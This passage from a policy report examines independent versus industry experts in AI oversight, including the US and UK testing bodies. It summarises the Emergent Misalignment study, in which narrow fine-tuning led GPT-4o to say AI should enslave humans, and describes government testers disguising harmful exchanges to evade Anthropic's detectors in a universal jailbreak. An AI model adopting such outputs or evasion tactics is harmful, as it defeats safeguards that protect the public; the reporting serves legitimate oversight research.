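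Gnewuch and colleagues provide slightly more direct evidence, since they studied what company-funded papers cite. Those papers favoured recent work and cited other company-funded papers about 2% more often than papers with other funding. If company-funded academics mostly read each other's work, their mistakes will be more alike, and a regulator gains less by averaging their opinions. But the difference is small, and part of it may arise because these academics work on the same topics.

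Evidence that money distorts research is much stronger for tobacco, the comparison that gives *The Grey Hoodie Project* its name. By 1986 the industry's Council for Tobacco Research had spent more than $130 million on independent scientists, who had published nearly 2,600 papers. *The Grey Hoodie Project* describes how those who chose the projects, usually lawyers, rejected any proposal that acknowledged that smoking was dangerous or nicotine addictive, and favoured research on other possible causes of lung cancer, such as keeping birds as pets. This selection would have made the research as a whole misleading even if every study was honest and accurate.

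If AI companies had a similar effect, researchers would have to look for subjects that few people study because nobody will pay for the work. Comparing the conclusions of individual papers would not reveal the effect. Abdalla and Abdalla don't claim that technology companies intend to influence academics, and the tobacco companies' motives became known only when lawsuits exposed their files.

A direct test for AI would take a question that many teams have studied, such as whether a certain safeguard survives further training, and compare the answers of teams with and without company funding that used the same model. A charity or government could award the company-financed grants by lottery among qualified applicants, so that companies couldn't pick researchers who already agree with them. Until someone runs a similar test, regulators have to guess the effect of company funding from other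 industries. Their guesses will differ greatly depending on whether they look at drug committees, where company ties shifted votes modestly, or at tobacco.

Uncertainty about the average matters less when a regulator is choosing a particular person. If two candidates are equally good, but one's laboratory would close without a developer's grant, the regulator can pick the other.

### What academics can find out from outside

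An academic with no industry ties may still be of little use to a regulator if she can't examine the AI system. How much this limits her depends on what the regulator wants to know.

| Supervisor's question | What an outsider needs | Can she answer it without the company's help? |
|---|---|---|
| Does a test measure what the developer claims? | The questions, scoring rules and results | Yes, if the developer or regulator shares them |
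| Can customers get round a released model's safeguards? | Ordinary paid access | Often, if she finds a way |
| Why do models behave in a certain way? | A similar model that anyone can download | For that model, but perhaps not for the frontier one |
| How does a product affect its users? | Surveys, experiments or usage records | In part |
| What can an unreleased model do with its safeguards off? | The model itself | No |
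| Did the company follow its own safety procedures? | Internal records and staff interviews | No |

Checking the quality of tests needs hardly any computing power. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 published tests of language models and found that only 16% of the studies used statistical methods to compare models. This is a serious weakness because small differences in scores can be due to chance. If a model passes 70 of 100 safety questions, the margin of error is about nine percentage points either way, so a rise to 74 may not be a real improvement. A statistician who has never trained a model can spot this problem in a safety case where an engineer who has trained several might miss it.

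Outsiders can also find dangers in commercial models. For *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues, a group from non-profits and universities, trained GPT-4o through OpenAI's public service for adapting its models. They used 6,000 examples of an assistant giving users code with security flaws and not mentioning the flaws. About 20% of the adapted model's answers to selected questions unrelated to code were then harmful or hostile, including statements that AI should enslave humans. *Nature* published a version of the work in January 2026. A regulator could use this result immediately by asking developers whether they test how models behave after customers adapt them for a narrow purpose.

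In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect in downloadable models with as few as half a billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. A model that small runs on one GPU. In related interpretability research, which traces a model's behaviour to its internal workings, the group found a pattern of activity that they could remove to suppress much of the bad behaviour. A university laboratory can study this kind of problem well. But frontier models are vastly larger, and their developers may train them differently, so someone with access would have to check whether the same remedy works on them. The work also shows how academia and industry mix in this field, since its co-author Neel Nanda leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind.

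A supervisor should give a lot of weight to outside evidence that reveals a fault, but rather little to a failure to find one. If a professor with a paid account gets a model to explain how to make a weapon, the safeguard has failed, regardless of who funds her. If she tries for a month and fails, the safeguard may be sound, or she may have lacked the time, computing power or inside information that a determined attacker would have.

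According to *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, journals routinely publish companies' studies of people without the ethics-board approval they require of other scientists. Companies can therefore run and publish experiments on their users that university researchers may not ethically repeat. A regulator may then have only the company's result, because an academic can comment on the method but not rerun the study.

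A regulator could close part of the gap by sharing its access to models with academics. If it has the legal power to demand a model for testing, it can let outside researchers test the model on the regulator's or developer's computers, under confidentiality rules. The researchers would then not need a large university cluster or the company's goodwill. Interpretability work is harder to arrange because it usually requires access to the model's weights, which developers guard closely. The researchers would also have to accept limits on what they may publish, and freedom to publish is one of the main advantages academics have over company staff.

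## What AI experts and the public say in surveys and interviews

In the models of biased advisers, a second adviser with the same bias as the first adds little, even if she has no financial conflict of interest. Academics are therefore more useful to a regulator if they think differently from company staff, as well as being paid by someone else. Surveys can show whether the two groups differ on average, but they are much weaker evidence of whose advice is better.

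### University and company experts

Between August and October 2024, the American polling organisation Pew Research Center (2025) surveyed 1,013 AI experts living in the United States. Its researchers drew them from a list of 8,377 authors and speakers at 21 conferences, ranging from NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, to trade events on AI in finance. Few people answered the early invitations, so the researchers rewrote them, waited for the autumn term and offered a $25 gift card. About 12% of those listed completed the survey, including roughly 670 who worked at a college or university and 210 at a private company.

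| Answer | University experts | Company experts |
|---|---|---|
| Little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 60% | 39% |
| Little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively | 56% | 48% |
| AI will be good for the United States over the next 20 years | 55% | 63% |
| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 45% | 54% |
| AI is more likely to benefit than harm them personally | 75% | 80% |

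The 21-point gap in confidence in companies is far too large to be explained by sampling error. If the respondents were a random sample, the margin of error for that gap would be about eight points either way. The gaps of eight or nine points only just exceed their margins of error, and the five-point gap is within its margin. Pew Research Center describes the two groups' views of government as similar.

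There is less evidence on how much regulation the experts want. About 56% of all the experts worried more that the government would do too little to regulate AI than that it would go too far, and 21% were unsure. The published chapter on regulation does not break down these answers by employer, so it cannot show whether academics want stricter rules than company experts do.

Neither the university experts nor the company experts exactly match the people a regulator would choose from. Since 40% of all respondents were students, many of the university experts were probably doctoral students. The company experts could work for any business, including a bank that only uses AI, and staff at frontier companies may trust their employers more or less than these experts do. Respondents also answered before the American administration changed in January 2025, which may have altered opinions of the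 government.

McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, quote one company expert who doubted that responsibility had enough influence on what companies build and how quickly they release it. If a regulator drew five advisers at random from the company experts in the survey, there would be a 92% chance that at least one had little confidence in companies, but only a 30% chance that most of the panel did. Replacing two of the five with university experts would raise the second figure to 45%. The same replacement would raise the chance that most of the panel had little confidence in government only from 46% to 52%.

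Members of real panels are not chosen at random. A company is unlikely to send its sharpest internal critic to advise a regulator, and an engineer who has doubts may keep quiet in front of colleagues. An actual all-industry panel could therefore be more trusting than this calculation implies, and academics would then make a bigger difference.

Company experts' greater trust in companies has at least three possible explanations, and the survey fits all three equally well. These experts may have seen careful work that outsiders never see. Their pay may have biased them. Or people who distrust AI companies may take jobs elsewhere, in which case working at a company didn't change anyone's views. The regulator should give company experts more weight if the first explanation is right, and less if the second is right.

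To learn who is more accurate, researchers would have to ask for forecasts that can be checked later. Before a release, for example, they could ask experts from both groups for the probability that outsiders will bypass a particular safeguard within a month. The penalty for each forecast could be the square of its distance from the outcome. If outsiders succeed, an expert who said 80% gets a penalty of 0.04 and one who said 30% gets 0.49. After enough forecasts, a regulator would know which experts to believe about safeguards, though not about harms that take years to appear.

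### What outsiders believe about company influence

Wei and colleagues studied what people outside the AI companies think those companies do to influence American policy. They interviewed 17 people in January and February 2024. Two were a current and a former congressional staffer, five worked at universities and research organisations, and six worked at American think tanks, an advocacy group and a charitable foundation. The other four worked at think tanks in Britain and the European Union. The researchers looked for people with varied outlooks, found some of them through referrals, and approached nobody who was then working for a developer of general-purpose models.

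Regulatory capture requires both industry influence and harm to the public interest, so it does not include a bad rule that officials wrote without prompting from industry, or successful lobbying for a good rule. Most interviewees did not think American AI policy was already captured in this sense, although many worried about how much influence companies had. The majority feared that capture would lead to weak rules or none at all. Only three discussed the older worry that large companies would use regulation to keep out competitors.

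Wei and colleagues list 15 mechanisms of influence. Interviewees most often picked out these as important in AI policy:

| Mechanism | What companies do | Interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steer discussion towards some problems and remedies and away from others | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobby, hold private meetings, speak at hearings | 13 |
| Academic capture | Influence researchers, who then influence officials | 10 |
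| Information management | Withhold facts or release only favourable ones | 9 |
| Status | Benefit from officials' deference to technical or social standing | 7 |
| Media capture | Influence journalists and what they publish | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Give money to campaigns or presents to officials | 4 |

These counts are a weak measure of how often each mechanism occurs. The interviewer showed people a table of mechanisms and asked which ones mattered most, so the table probably prompted some of the answers. The sample was also small. Even if the 17 interviewees had been randomly selected policy experts, 10 mentions would be compatible with anywhere from about 36% to 78% of such experts holding that view. The interviews are more useful for identifying practices to look for.

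Public records back up some of the beliefs. Wei and colleagues cite an analysis that found industry had hired 85% of the lobbyists working on AI in Washington in 2023. The claims about academics rest more on anecdote. One AI ethics researcher recalled asking a small group at a conference, all very critical of corporate influence, how many had ever been affiliated with DeepMind. A large share had. The researcher told the story to show how common industry ties are, but it also shows that people with such ties can remain critical of industry.

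Some interviewees said that company executives who oppose regulation often dismiss other experts as out of date and praise "the builders", who supposedly understand AI too well to fear it. If officials accept this, an academic can have a seat on a panel and still have little effect on its conclusions. A former congressional staffer remembered a hearing to which a cryptocurrency exchange sent former senior officials it had hired. They gave Congress helpful information mixed with points that suited the company. An outside expert is well placed to separate the two.

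Adding technical academics could also worsen one of the reported problems. According to one interviewee, companies like to argue about technical details because they have more data than anyone else, which makes it hard for civil-society groups to take part. A machine-learning professor might prolong that argument while nobody asks whether the product should be on sale at all. Another interviewee thought that technical staff in congressional offices made the most extreme forms of regulation less likely. Wei and colleagues reply that more moderate rules are sometimes better, which is fair because a strict rule based on a technical mistake may not protect anyone.

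The study mainly recommends more technical capacity in government and civil society. It also suggests that academics should have funding, computing power and data from outside industry, and that agencies could set up advisory boards or appoint public advocates. Outside groups should be able to take part before officials start drafting, because the first draft settles so much. To deal with staff who move between government and industry, ethics offices would need people who understand the various jobs at AI companies, and government would have to become a more attractive employer.

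Most interviewees doubted that transparency rules would be enough, which is consistent with the mixed results of the disclosure experiments. Many saw no good specific remedy for cultural capture, in which officials come to share the assumptions of company staff. Wei and colleagues call their proposals preliminary and did not test them. They also did not look for ways industry influence benefits the public, so the study cannot show whether a given restriction on industry advisers would do more good than harm.

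### Disagreement within the groups

The interviews also give reason to doubt that members' employers are a good measure of a panel's diversity. Wei and colleagues approached nobody who worked for a developer of general-purpose models, yet their interviewees named 14 different goals for AI regulation. Preventing harm came up in 15 interviews, and no other goal came up in more than seven. An AI ethics researcher complained that attention to text and image generators lets police, military and surveillance uses go unnoticed. An economist at a think tank dismissed the idea that regulation would create barriers to entry in an industry where a training run costs billions of dollars. A regulator could appoint either of them as its independent expert, but the choice would change which questions the panel spent its time on.

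Among the experts Pew Research Center surveyed, 63% of men but only 36% of women expected AI to be good for the United States. This 27-point gap is more than three times the gap between company and university experts on the same question. If five company experts were chosen at random for a panel, there is a 73% chance that a majority would expect AI to be good for the country. Replacing two of them with university experts lowers the chance to 68%. For a panel of five men, the chance is also 73%, and replacing two of them with women lowers it to 54%.

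This comparison doesn't justify using gender to predict an expert's opinions. Men and women in the survey may work in different branches of the field, and the published tables do not separate the effect of gender from that of discipline. The comparison does show that experts disagree about AI for reasons that have little to do with who employs them. However, employer makes a large difference to their confidence in companies, which probably affects how hard an adviser will question a developer's safety case.

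A regulator that wants advisers who disagree could ask candidates which harms worry them most and what test result would persuade them to delay a release. It could then choose people with different answers as well as different employers. Candidates might say whatever they thought would get them appointed, or a minister might use the answers to keep out critics. Publishing the questions and answers would make either harder to hide.

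Academics also differ from the public. Among university experts, 55% expected AI to be good for the country, compared with 17% of American adults. Some 56% of the public were very or extremely concerned about job losses, compared with 25% of all the experts. Adding professors to a panel of engineers therefore does little to bring in the views of people who fear for their jobs.

### Whom the public wants to test AI

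Vigers and Lall's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* reports on a national survey that Gallup ran in 2025 with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a non-profit concerned with American technological competitiveness. In the survey, 72% of adults said that independent experts should test and evaluate the safety of AI systems before release. Fewer said that the government should do this (48%) or that each company should test its own systems (37%).

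These figures add up to 157%, so people could evidently choose more than one tester. At least 20% must have chosen both independent experts and the government, and at least 9% both independent experts and the companies, so some supporters of outside testing also want companies to take part. On who should write the rules, 54% chose the government, 53% chose companies working together, and 16% wanted each company to make its own.

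The 72% also partly reflects the appeal of the phrase "independent experts", which Gallup's article leaves undefined. Hardly anyone would object to a person who is both independent and expert. The other two choices were institutions with poor reputations, so testers who belonged to neither would look good by comparison, regardless of who they were. In Pew Research Center's survey of the public, 62% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and 59% had little or no confidence in companies to use it responsibly.

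Other polls have similar wording problems. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for tighter control of advanced AI, asked Americans who should determine how such systems develop. International scientific organisations, national regulatory agencies and independent scientific organisations took the top three places, ahead of the companies. But deciding whether a technology should exist is a different job from testing a product. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) asked people how far they supported or opposed having "independent, third-party evaluators" review the most powerful systems before deployment. This question covered a single proposal, so people did not have to choose between kinds of evaluator.

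A regulator can reasonably conclude that most people would not be satisfied if AI companies were the only ones testing their own models. This may not change with time, since Gallup's *SCSP American Priorities for AI* (2026) found that trust in AI remained low even though more people were using it. The polls are not evidence that the public's preferred testers would find more faults, because few respondents can know how well anyone tests a frontier model.

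A better poll would describe the testers. It could ask one random group about "independent experts", a second about university researchers whose laboratories receive grants from AI companies, a third about private firms that the developer pays to do the testing, and a fourth about engineers who left an AI company last year and have sold their shares. If support were much lower in the last three groups than in the first, most of the 72% support would be for a kind of expert that regulators may have trouble finding.

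## The American record: a testing centre and its disputed appointments

The US government has had its own AI testers since November 2023, when the Biden administration set up the AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. By November 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, because the president had told officials to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The centre is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), within the Department of Commerce. In April 2026 the government picked an industry technologist to run the centre, then changed its mind within days and appointed a research manager. The government was deciding whether to trust someone who had just left a frontier company to test that company's models.

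### Able testers with little money and no legal power

The centre's scientists test whether AI models can carry out hacking attacks or help someone develop a weapon, according to SC Media's *Head of federal AI testing lab resigns after three months*. Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* lists Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft and xAI among the companies they work with. The scientists have also published tests of Chinese models. By May 2026 they had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to Goldman's (2026) *Trump’s AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did*.

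Congress gives the centre $10 million a year. A government loan of $10 million, split over two years, brings the total for 2026 to about $15 million, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. At Thomas's benchmark of $1 million a year for a good AI engineer, that would pay for 15 engineers and leave nothing for computers. The British institute has almost six times as much.

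The centre has still attracted good people. Its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead OpenAI's work on model alignment, or getting models to do what people intend. Transformer reports a widespread view that the centre has some of the strongest technical talent in Washington. Transformer's main funder is the AI safety donor Coefficient Giving, so its journalists may be inclined to think well of the centre. But Senator Ted Budd, a Republican with no obvious reason to flatter an office that Biden founded, also describes the centre's experts as a trusted resource for American AI companies in a letter (Office of Senator Budd, 2026).

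Keeping leaders has been harder. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director, announced in February 2025 that she was leaving, and she later joined Anthropic. NIST's director had left a few weeks before her announcement. Fortune (2025) quoted a critic who feared that the new administration's pursuit of efficiency would cripple the institute.

Companies give the centre access to their models voluntarily, and neither they nor other government departments have to act on its findings. It is therefore not a supervisor in Wills's sense. Its staff can gather non-public information as long as companies cooperate, but they cannot delay a release or require a company to fix a model.

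### Three heads in four months

Collin Burns had worked as a researcher at OpenAI and then, from December 2024, on the technical staff at Anthropic, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. In April 2026 the Department of Commerce chose him to direct the centre. By 23 April it had chosen Chris Fall instead. Reporters disagree about whether Burns had already started work and why he lost the job.

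Mitchell (2026) gives the department's version in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, a story for the Daily Signal, a conservative news site. The site originally reported that Burns would leave the centre, but later corrected this.

| Account | Had Burns taken office? | Why he lost the job |
|---|---|---|
| The Washington Post, as MeriTalk relates it | Yes, and officials asked him to resign | The White House realised that he had worked for Anthropic |
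| Transformer | Yes, he was four days into the job | In part, the administration's antipathy towards Anthropic |
| Goldman | Yes, for a few days | Unnamed officials told reporters that they had not known about the appointment |
| Mitchell, citing the department | No, he was still "in the onboarding process" | The department decided to go in a different direction |

The accounts may differ less than they seem to. New employees are often still filling in forms in their first week, so "four days into his tenure" and "in the onboarding process" could describe the same few days. White House officials who hadn't known about the appointment could also have objected to the Anthropic connection as soon as they learned of it. None of the four accounts cites Burns's ability as a reason.

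Fall had spent his career in government and research management. Bennet (2026), in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, lists posts at the Office of Naval Research, the White House science office and the Department of Energy, where he ran the Office of Science during Trump's first term. He then became a vice president at MITRE, a technical research non-profit, and a senior adviser at the Department of Commerce. None of these jobs was at a frontier AI company.

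The department confirmed on 20 July that Fall had resigned after about three months, and gave no reason. A department official told Axios' *Scoop* that the appointment had always been temporary, but in April the department had announced Fall simply as "the next Director". Arvind Raman, who had become director of NIST on 30 June, took over as acting head of the centre. He had been dean of engineering at Purdue University, so an academic now runs the centre, alongside the rest of NIST. The department expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but the centre still had none in early November, according to Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*.

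### A conflict of interest or a quarrel with Anthropic

Burns did have a conflict of interest, since he would have overseen tests of his recent employer's models. In June 2026, the Department of Commerce imposed export controls on Anthropic's new models because of their hacking abilities, then lifted them about two weeks later. Mitchell (2026) reports in *SCOOP* that Anthropic announced at the time that the centre's researchers had tested its safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If Burns had been in charge, the company's critics would have had an easy reason to dismiss that finding, and Kelly's move to Anthropic would have made it even easier to dismiss.

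Officials could have dealt with the conflict without removing Burns. American criminal law bars federal employees from working on a particular matter that would affect their own finances, unless they get a waiver or fall under an exemption. If Burns held Anthropic shares, he could have sold them or handed decisions about the company to a deputy. Recusal would have limited his role considerably, because Anthropic is one of only a few companies whose models the centre tests. But no account of his removal mentions that anyone discussed shares, recusal or divestment, or objected to his time at OpenAI, although the centre tests OpenAI's models too.

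The administration was also fighting with Anthropic. The company had refused to let the Pentagon use its models without restriction, and the defence secretary had declared it a "supply chain risk to national security". 404 Media reported that David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the president's chief adviser on AI, had accused it of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". According to Fortune (2026), Trump's officials had attacked no other technology company in this way.

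Hostility to Anthropic therefore explains the removal better than a general concern about conflicts of interest, though the evidence comes largely from anonymous officials. A clearer test would be the appointment of a former Google or xAI engineer with a similar shareholding and equally recent employment. No such case arose, so nobody outside the administration can know whether the White House would have removed that person too.

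The episode also provides too little evidence to judge whether an engineer from a frontier company would lead the centre better than a research manager, because Burns was gone too soon to run anything and Fall had only three months. But it may affect who applies. An engineer who gives up a salary at a frontier company for this post now has to consider that she could lose the job within a week because the president's staff dislike her old employer.

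### Academics on loan to the Biden White House

Advisers from universities have faced a similar accusation. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets federal agencies borrow staff from universities and think tanks, which usually keep paying them. Jason Matheny, who had founded the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, held senior posts in the Biden White House in 2021 and 2022. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reports that Matheny used the act to bring in Benjamin Buchanan, who ran a CSET project on AI and cybersecurity, to help write AI policy.

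The objection concerns who funded CSET. Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, gave the centre $97 million between 2019 and 2021, nearly all of its funding. The foundation's main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, was also an early investor in Anthropic. Buchanan became one of the main designers of Biden's restrictions on exporting advanced chips to China. In 2025 Anthropic urged the new administration to keep those restrictions.

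Republican Senator Ted Cruz had already written to federal agencies about such arrangements in 2024. He argued there were "reasonable concerns" that borrowed AI staff were shaping policy to benefit their organisations' funders. He also claimed that large AI companies were using these staff to influence the administration from the inside and hold back competitors.

Buchanan told the Washington Examiner in reply that he had followed every legal and ethics rule and had answered only to the president and senior White House staff. Congress passed the act to bring technical academics into government, he said, and Trump has also used it to hire AI experts.

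The evidence against Buchanan is rather thin. Georgetown paid his salary, but the federal government reimbursed the university every month, so Moskovitz's money did not pay for his White House work. Anthropic's later support for the chip controls does not show that it helped create them, because a company can agree with a policy for its own reasons. The Washington Examiner acknowledges that donors often choose people who already agree with them, as drug companies may do.

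Still, Buchanan was on leave from an institution that depended on one foundation, and he could expect to return. He could have fully declared his shares and salary without mentioning that the foundation's donor, Moskovitz, held a stake in Anthropic. Moskovitz moved that stake, by then reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity in 2025 to avoid the appearance of a conflict.

Critics objected to both Burns, who came from a company, and Buchanan, who came from a university, because of a connection with Anthropic, so hiring academics would not have prevented the argument. A published rule might have helped if it had set out in advance which ties disqualify an adviser, which require recusal and which need only be declared. Officials would then have had to show that Burns broke the rule, and Cruz would have had to show that Buchanan broke it or argue for a stricter one.

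### What became of the tests

The June dispute over Anthropic's models also raises doubts about how much influence the centre's advice has. The centre's staff seem to have tested the model only days before Anthropic took it offline, and Fall had reportedly been briefed on its abilities. According to Transformer, these evaluations had little influence. The decision came out of a struggle among people close to the president, including Sacks, chief of staff Susie Wiles, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and several business leaders. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) adds that Amazon raised concerns about Anthropic's safety with Bessent, who did not directly oversee AI testing. Companies could therefore advise the government informally, without sitting on a panel or declaring their interests.

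It is hard to prove that advice had no effect. If Anthropic described the testers' opinion of its safeguards correctly, the government's decision to lift the controls matched that opinion. Officials may have listened to the testers, or they may have given way to Bessent and Wiles, who wanted access to the models restored. But nobody had to wait for the centre's findings or explain why they rejected them, which would have been true even if every tester had been a professor. A law could leave such decisions with politicians while requiring them to read the centre's findings first and respond in writing.

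The House science committee advanced a bill in June 2026 to give the centre a permanent basis in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Transformer reports that the bill would raise the centre's funding to $20 million and require a study of whether it should leave NIST or have more authority. If the bill became law, a hostile president would find it harder to close the centre but could still ignore it.

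The centre has also lost its main way of influencing people outside government. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order on AI security. Under its main terms, as summarised in Senator Budd's letter, the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency are to develop a classified process for measuring the hacking abilities of advanced models, and the NSA's director decides when to share results with developers and researchers. A week later, the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House had told the centre to stop publishing its findings. According to The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026), the halt was to last until officials had put the order into effect.

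Some secrecy is reasonable, because a detailed account of how a model breaks into computer networks would help attackers. Budd accepts the need for security but asked the White House to let the centre publish where possible, since outside researchers build on its work. Without publication, academics cannot check the centre's methods, and the public has to rely on companies to learn what it found. When Anthropic announced in June that the testers thought highly of its safeguards, the centre was under orders not to publish its own assessments.

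Members of Congress asked in August why the reports had stopped. By November, officials had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office, according to two former officials who spoke anonymously to the Associated Press. Critics fear that the White House will alter or soften findings to suit the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. Both could happen, and outsiders would struggle to detect any softening while the reports remain secret.

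### Who advises the White House now

Technical advisers have been leaving the White House too. Sacks gave up his daily role earlier in 2026, and Sriram Krishnan, another investor who advised on AI, planned to leave by the end of June. Axios also reported that a senior adviser to the national cyber director was planning to leave, and described this as a further loss of technical expertise.

On 4 October Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, it has 120 days to report on AI risks, standards for advanced models, civil liberties and the dangers of too much regulation. The vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the Office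 of Personnel Management. Sacks and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, take part from outside government.

These people know a good deal about law, business and security. Clayton used to chair the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), according to Combs (2026) in *Donald Trump says Jay Clayton will lead AI 'super intelligence' task force*. Michael was a senior executive at Uber, and Kupor was a managing partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. None of them made a career in AI research. Clayton has cited risk management at the SEC and the Federal Reserve as a model, which is close to the bank supervision that Wills recommends. But bank supervisors have examiners who can read a bank's accounts, and the Force will need people who can interpret AI tests.

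One of Clayton's main priorities is a system for reporting incidents. In MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*, he cites a case in which Anthropic's AI agents, which carry out tasks without step-by-step instructions, submitted incomplete visa applications on a government website. The Force is considering whether to make reporting compulsory. That would give officials information that companies now share only by choice, but officials would still need technical staff to interpret it.

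Trump said the Force would consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies, according to Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Universities are not on that list, but academics may be able to contribute through the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, which Sacks now leads. At its first meeting, the Force asked the council to study three areas of risk, which RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026) lists as cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and the control of models. According to Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race*, the study will draw on experts including Nobel laureates.

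A prize-winning scientist may lack the relevant knowledge. A laureate in chemistry may be an excellent judge of whether a model could help somebody make a weapon but unable to judge whether a company can control its AI agents. The scientists' influence will also depend on who chooses them and who writes the conclusions. If the council published each expert's submission alongside its own report, readers could see which warnings the council had left out.

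The government is also borrowing technologists from companies. The Office of Personnel Management launched the US Tech Force in December 2025 to bring about 1,000 technologists into federal agencies for two-year terms, with technology companies as partners. The criminal law on financial interests covers these recruits as it would have covered Burns. An engineer who keeps shares in an AI company could work on a tax database without difficulty, but she would be much less useful at the testing centre, where she might have to avoid any work affecting that company.

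In November 2026 New York's governor launched a state programme in which more than 80 academic scientists will test AI systems through a centre at Binghamton University, according to Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models*. They will have computing power from a $500 million partnership between the state and private organisations, but they can study only what companies disclose publicly. From January 2027 a state law will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but it will not give the scientists access to unreleased models.

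That limit affects even tests that academics are good at designing. Sayash Kapoor, an incoming assistant professor at Berkeley, told the Associated Press that older tests of an AI agent might check only whether it booked the right flight. To find out whether it made a serious mistake along the way, a tester has to read every step it took. For an unreleased model, the company holds the records of those steps. The federal centre's staff may see them if the company agrees, but cannot currently publish what they find. The New York scientists have no right to see them.

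## The British institute and the European and UN expert panels

Academics who cannot examine an unreleased model have to rely on someone who can. Britain has hired its own technical staff and asks companies to let them test models before release. The European Union has given its AI Office legal power to demand information and appointed 60 outside experts to advise it. The United Nations has a 40-member scientific panel that assesses evidence but has no power over any company.

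### A laboratory inside a British ministry

Britain started a frontier AI taskforce in 2023 with £100 million, turned it into the AI Safety Institute that November, and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and in 2025 it had about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. That budget would have paid for fewer than 90 people at Thomas's benchmark of $1 million per engineer. The institute could afford more because its top advertised salary was about a fifth of that. Some able people will evidently take a large pay cut to test frontier models for a government.

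The institute's leaders have come from companies and universities. Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist, used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, led a governance team at OpenAI. Two Oxford professors, Christopher Summerfield and Yarin Gal, have served as research directors, and Summerfield previously worked at DeepMind. A team like this can settle many disagreements between engineers and academics before its advice reaches a minister.

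Ian Hogarth, the institute's first chair, had invested in AI start-ups. When he took the post in 2023, he agreed to sell his personal holdings in companies that built large general-purpose models or safety tools for them. This let Britain use an insider's knowledge while removing his financial stake in those companies. The institute's permanent staff are civil servants, who must declare relevant outside interests and may need permission for certain jobs for up to two years after they leave. But the government wrote these rules for the whole civil service, and departments usually publish the interests of only their most senior people, so the public cannot easily check whether a tester owns shares in the company whose model they are testing.

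Companies decide whether to give the institute a model before release. Politico reported in April 2024 that several leading companies had not yet done so, despite promises at an international summit the previous November. By the end of 2024, the institute and its American counterpart had jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. In 2025 both companies let government testers use versions of their models with some safeguards removed and gave them internal information about how the safeguards worked.

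The testers found weaknesses that the developers had missed. Anthropic wrote in September 2025 that British and American government teams had devised a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets a model to answer a wide range of forbidden requests. The teams disguised harmful exchanges so that Anthropic's detectors did not recognise them. Anthropic redesigned its safeguards instead of just blocking that technique. The same month, OpenAI wrote that the British institute had sent it more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse, and that some of the reports had led to repairs.

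In December 2025 the institute reported that it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. For one kind of biological request, its experts needed ten minutes to break one model's safeguards and more than seven hours to break those of a model released six months later. It is hard to know how much of this improvement came from the institute's reports, because the companies were also doing their own research. The companies also chose which of the institute's findings to publicise, and a company has little reason to announce a fault it decided not to repair.

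Like the American centre, the British institute cannot block a release. If a company dismisses a serious finding, the staff can warn ministers or publish it, but they may lose access to the company's next model if they publish. Ministers may also have reasons to avoid a dispute with the company. The government announced an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services on the day it renamed the institute, and it later signed a similar one with OpenAI. There is no public evidence that a minister has suppressed a finding, but the institute lacks the legal independence that would prevent this.

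### One expert in several publicly funded posts

The institute also funds outside researchers through its Alignment Project, which had received £27 million from government, industry and charitable partners by February 2026 (Kahl 2026, *One Expert, Many Seats*). Anthropic, whose models the institute tests, is one of the partners helping to pay for the project.

Yoshua Bengio joined the programme's advisory board in July 2025. He also leads one of its 60 funded projects, at LawZero, a non-profit he founded. He chaired the International AI Safety Report, which the British government commissioned. In April 2025 the government gave notice of a £720,000 contract, without competition, for Mila, a research institute he also founded. He sits on the EU's scientific panel, co-chairs the UN's, and chairs the group that advises Canada's AI safety institute.

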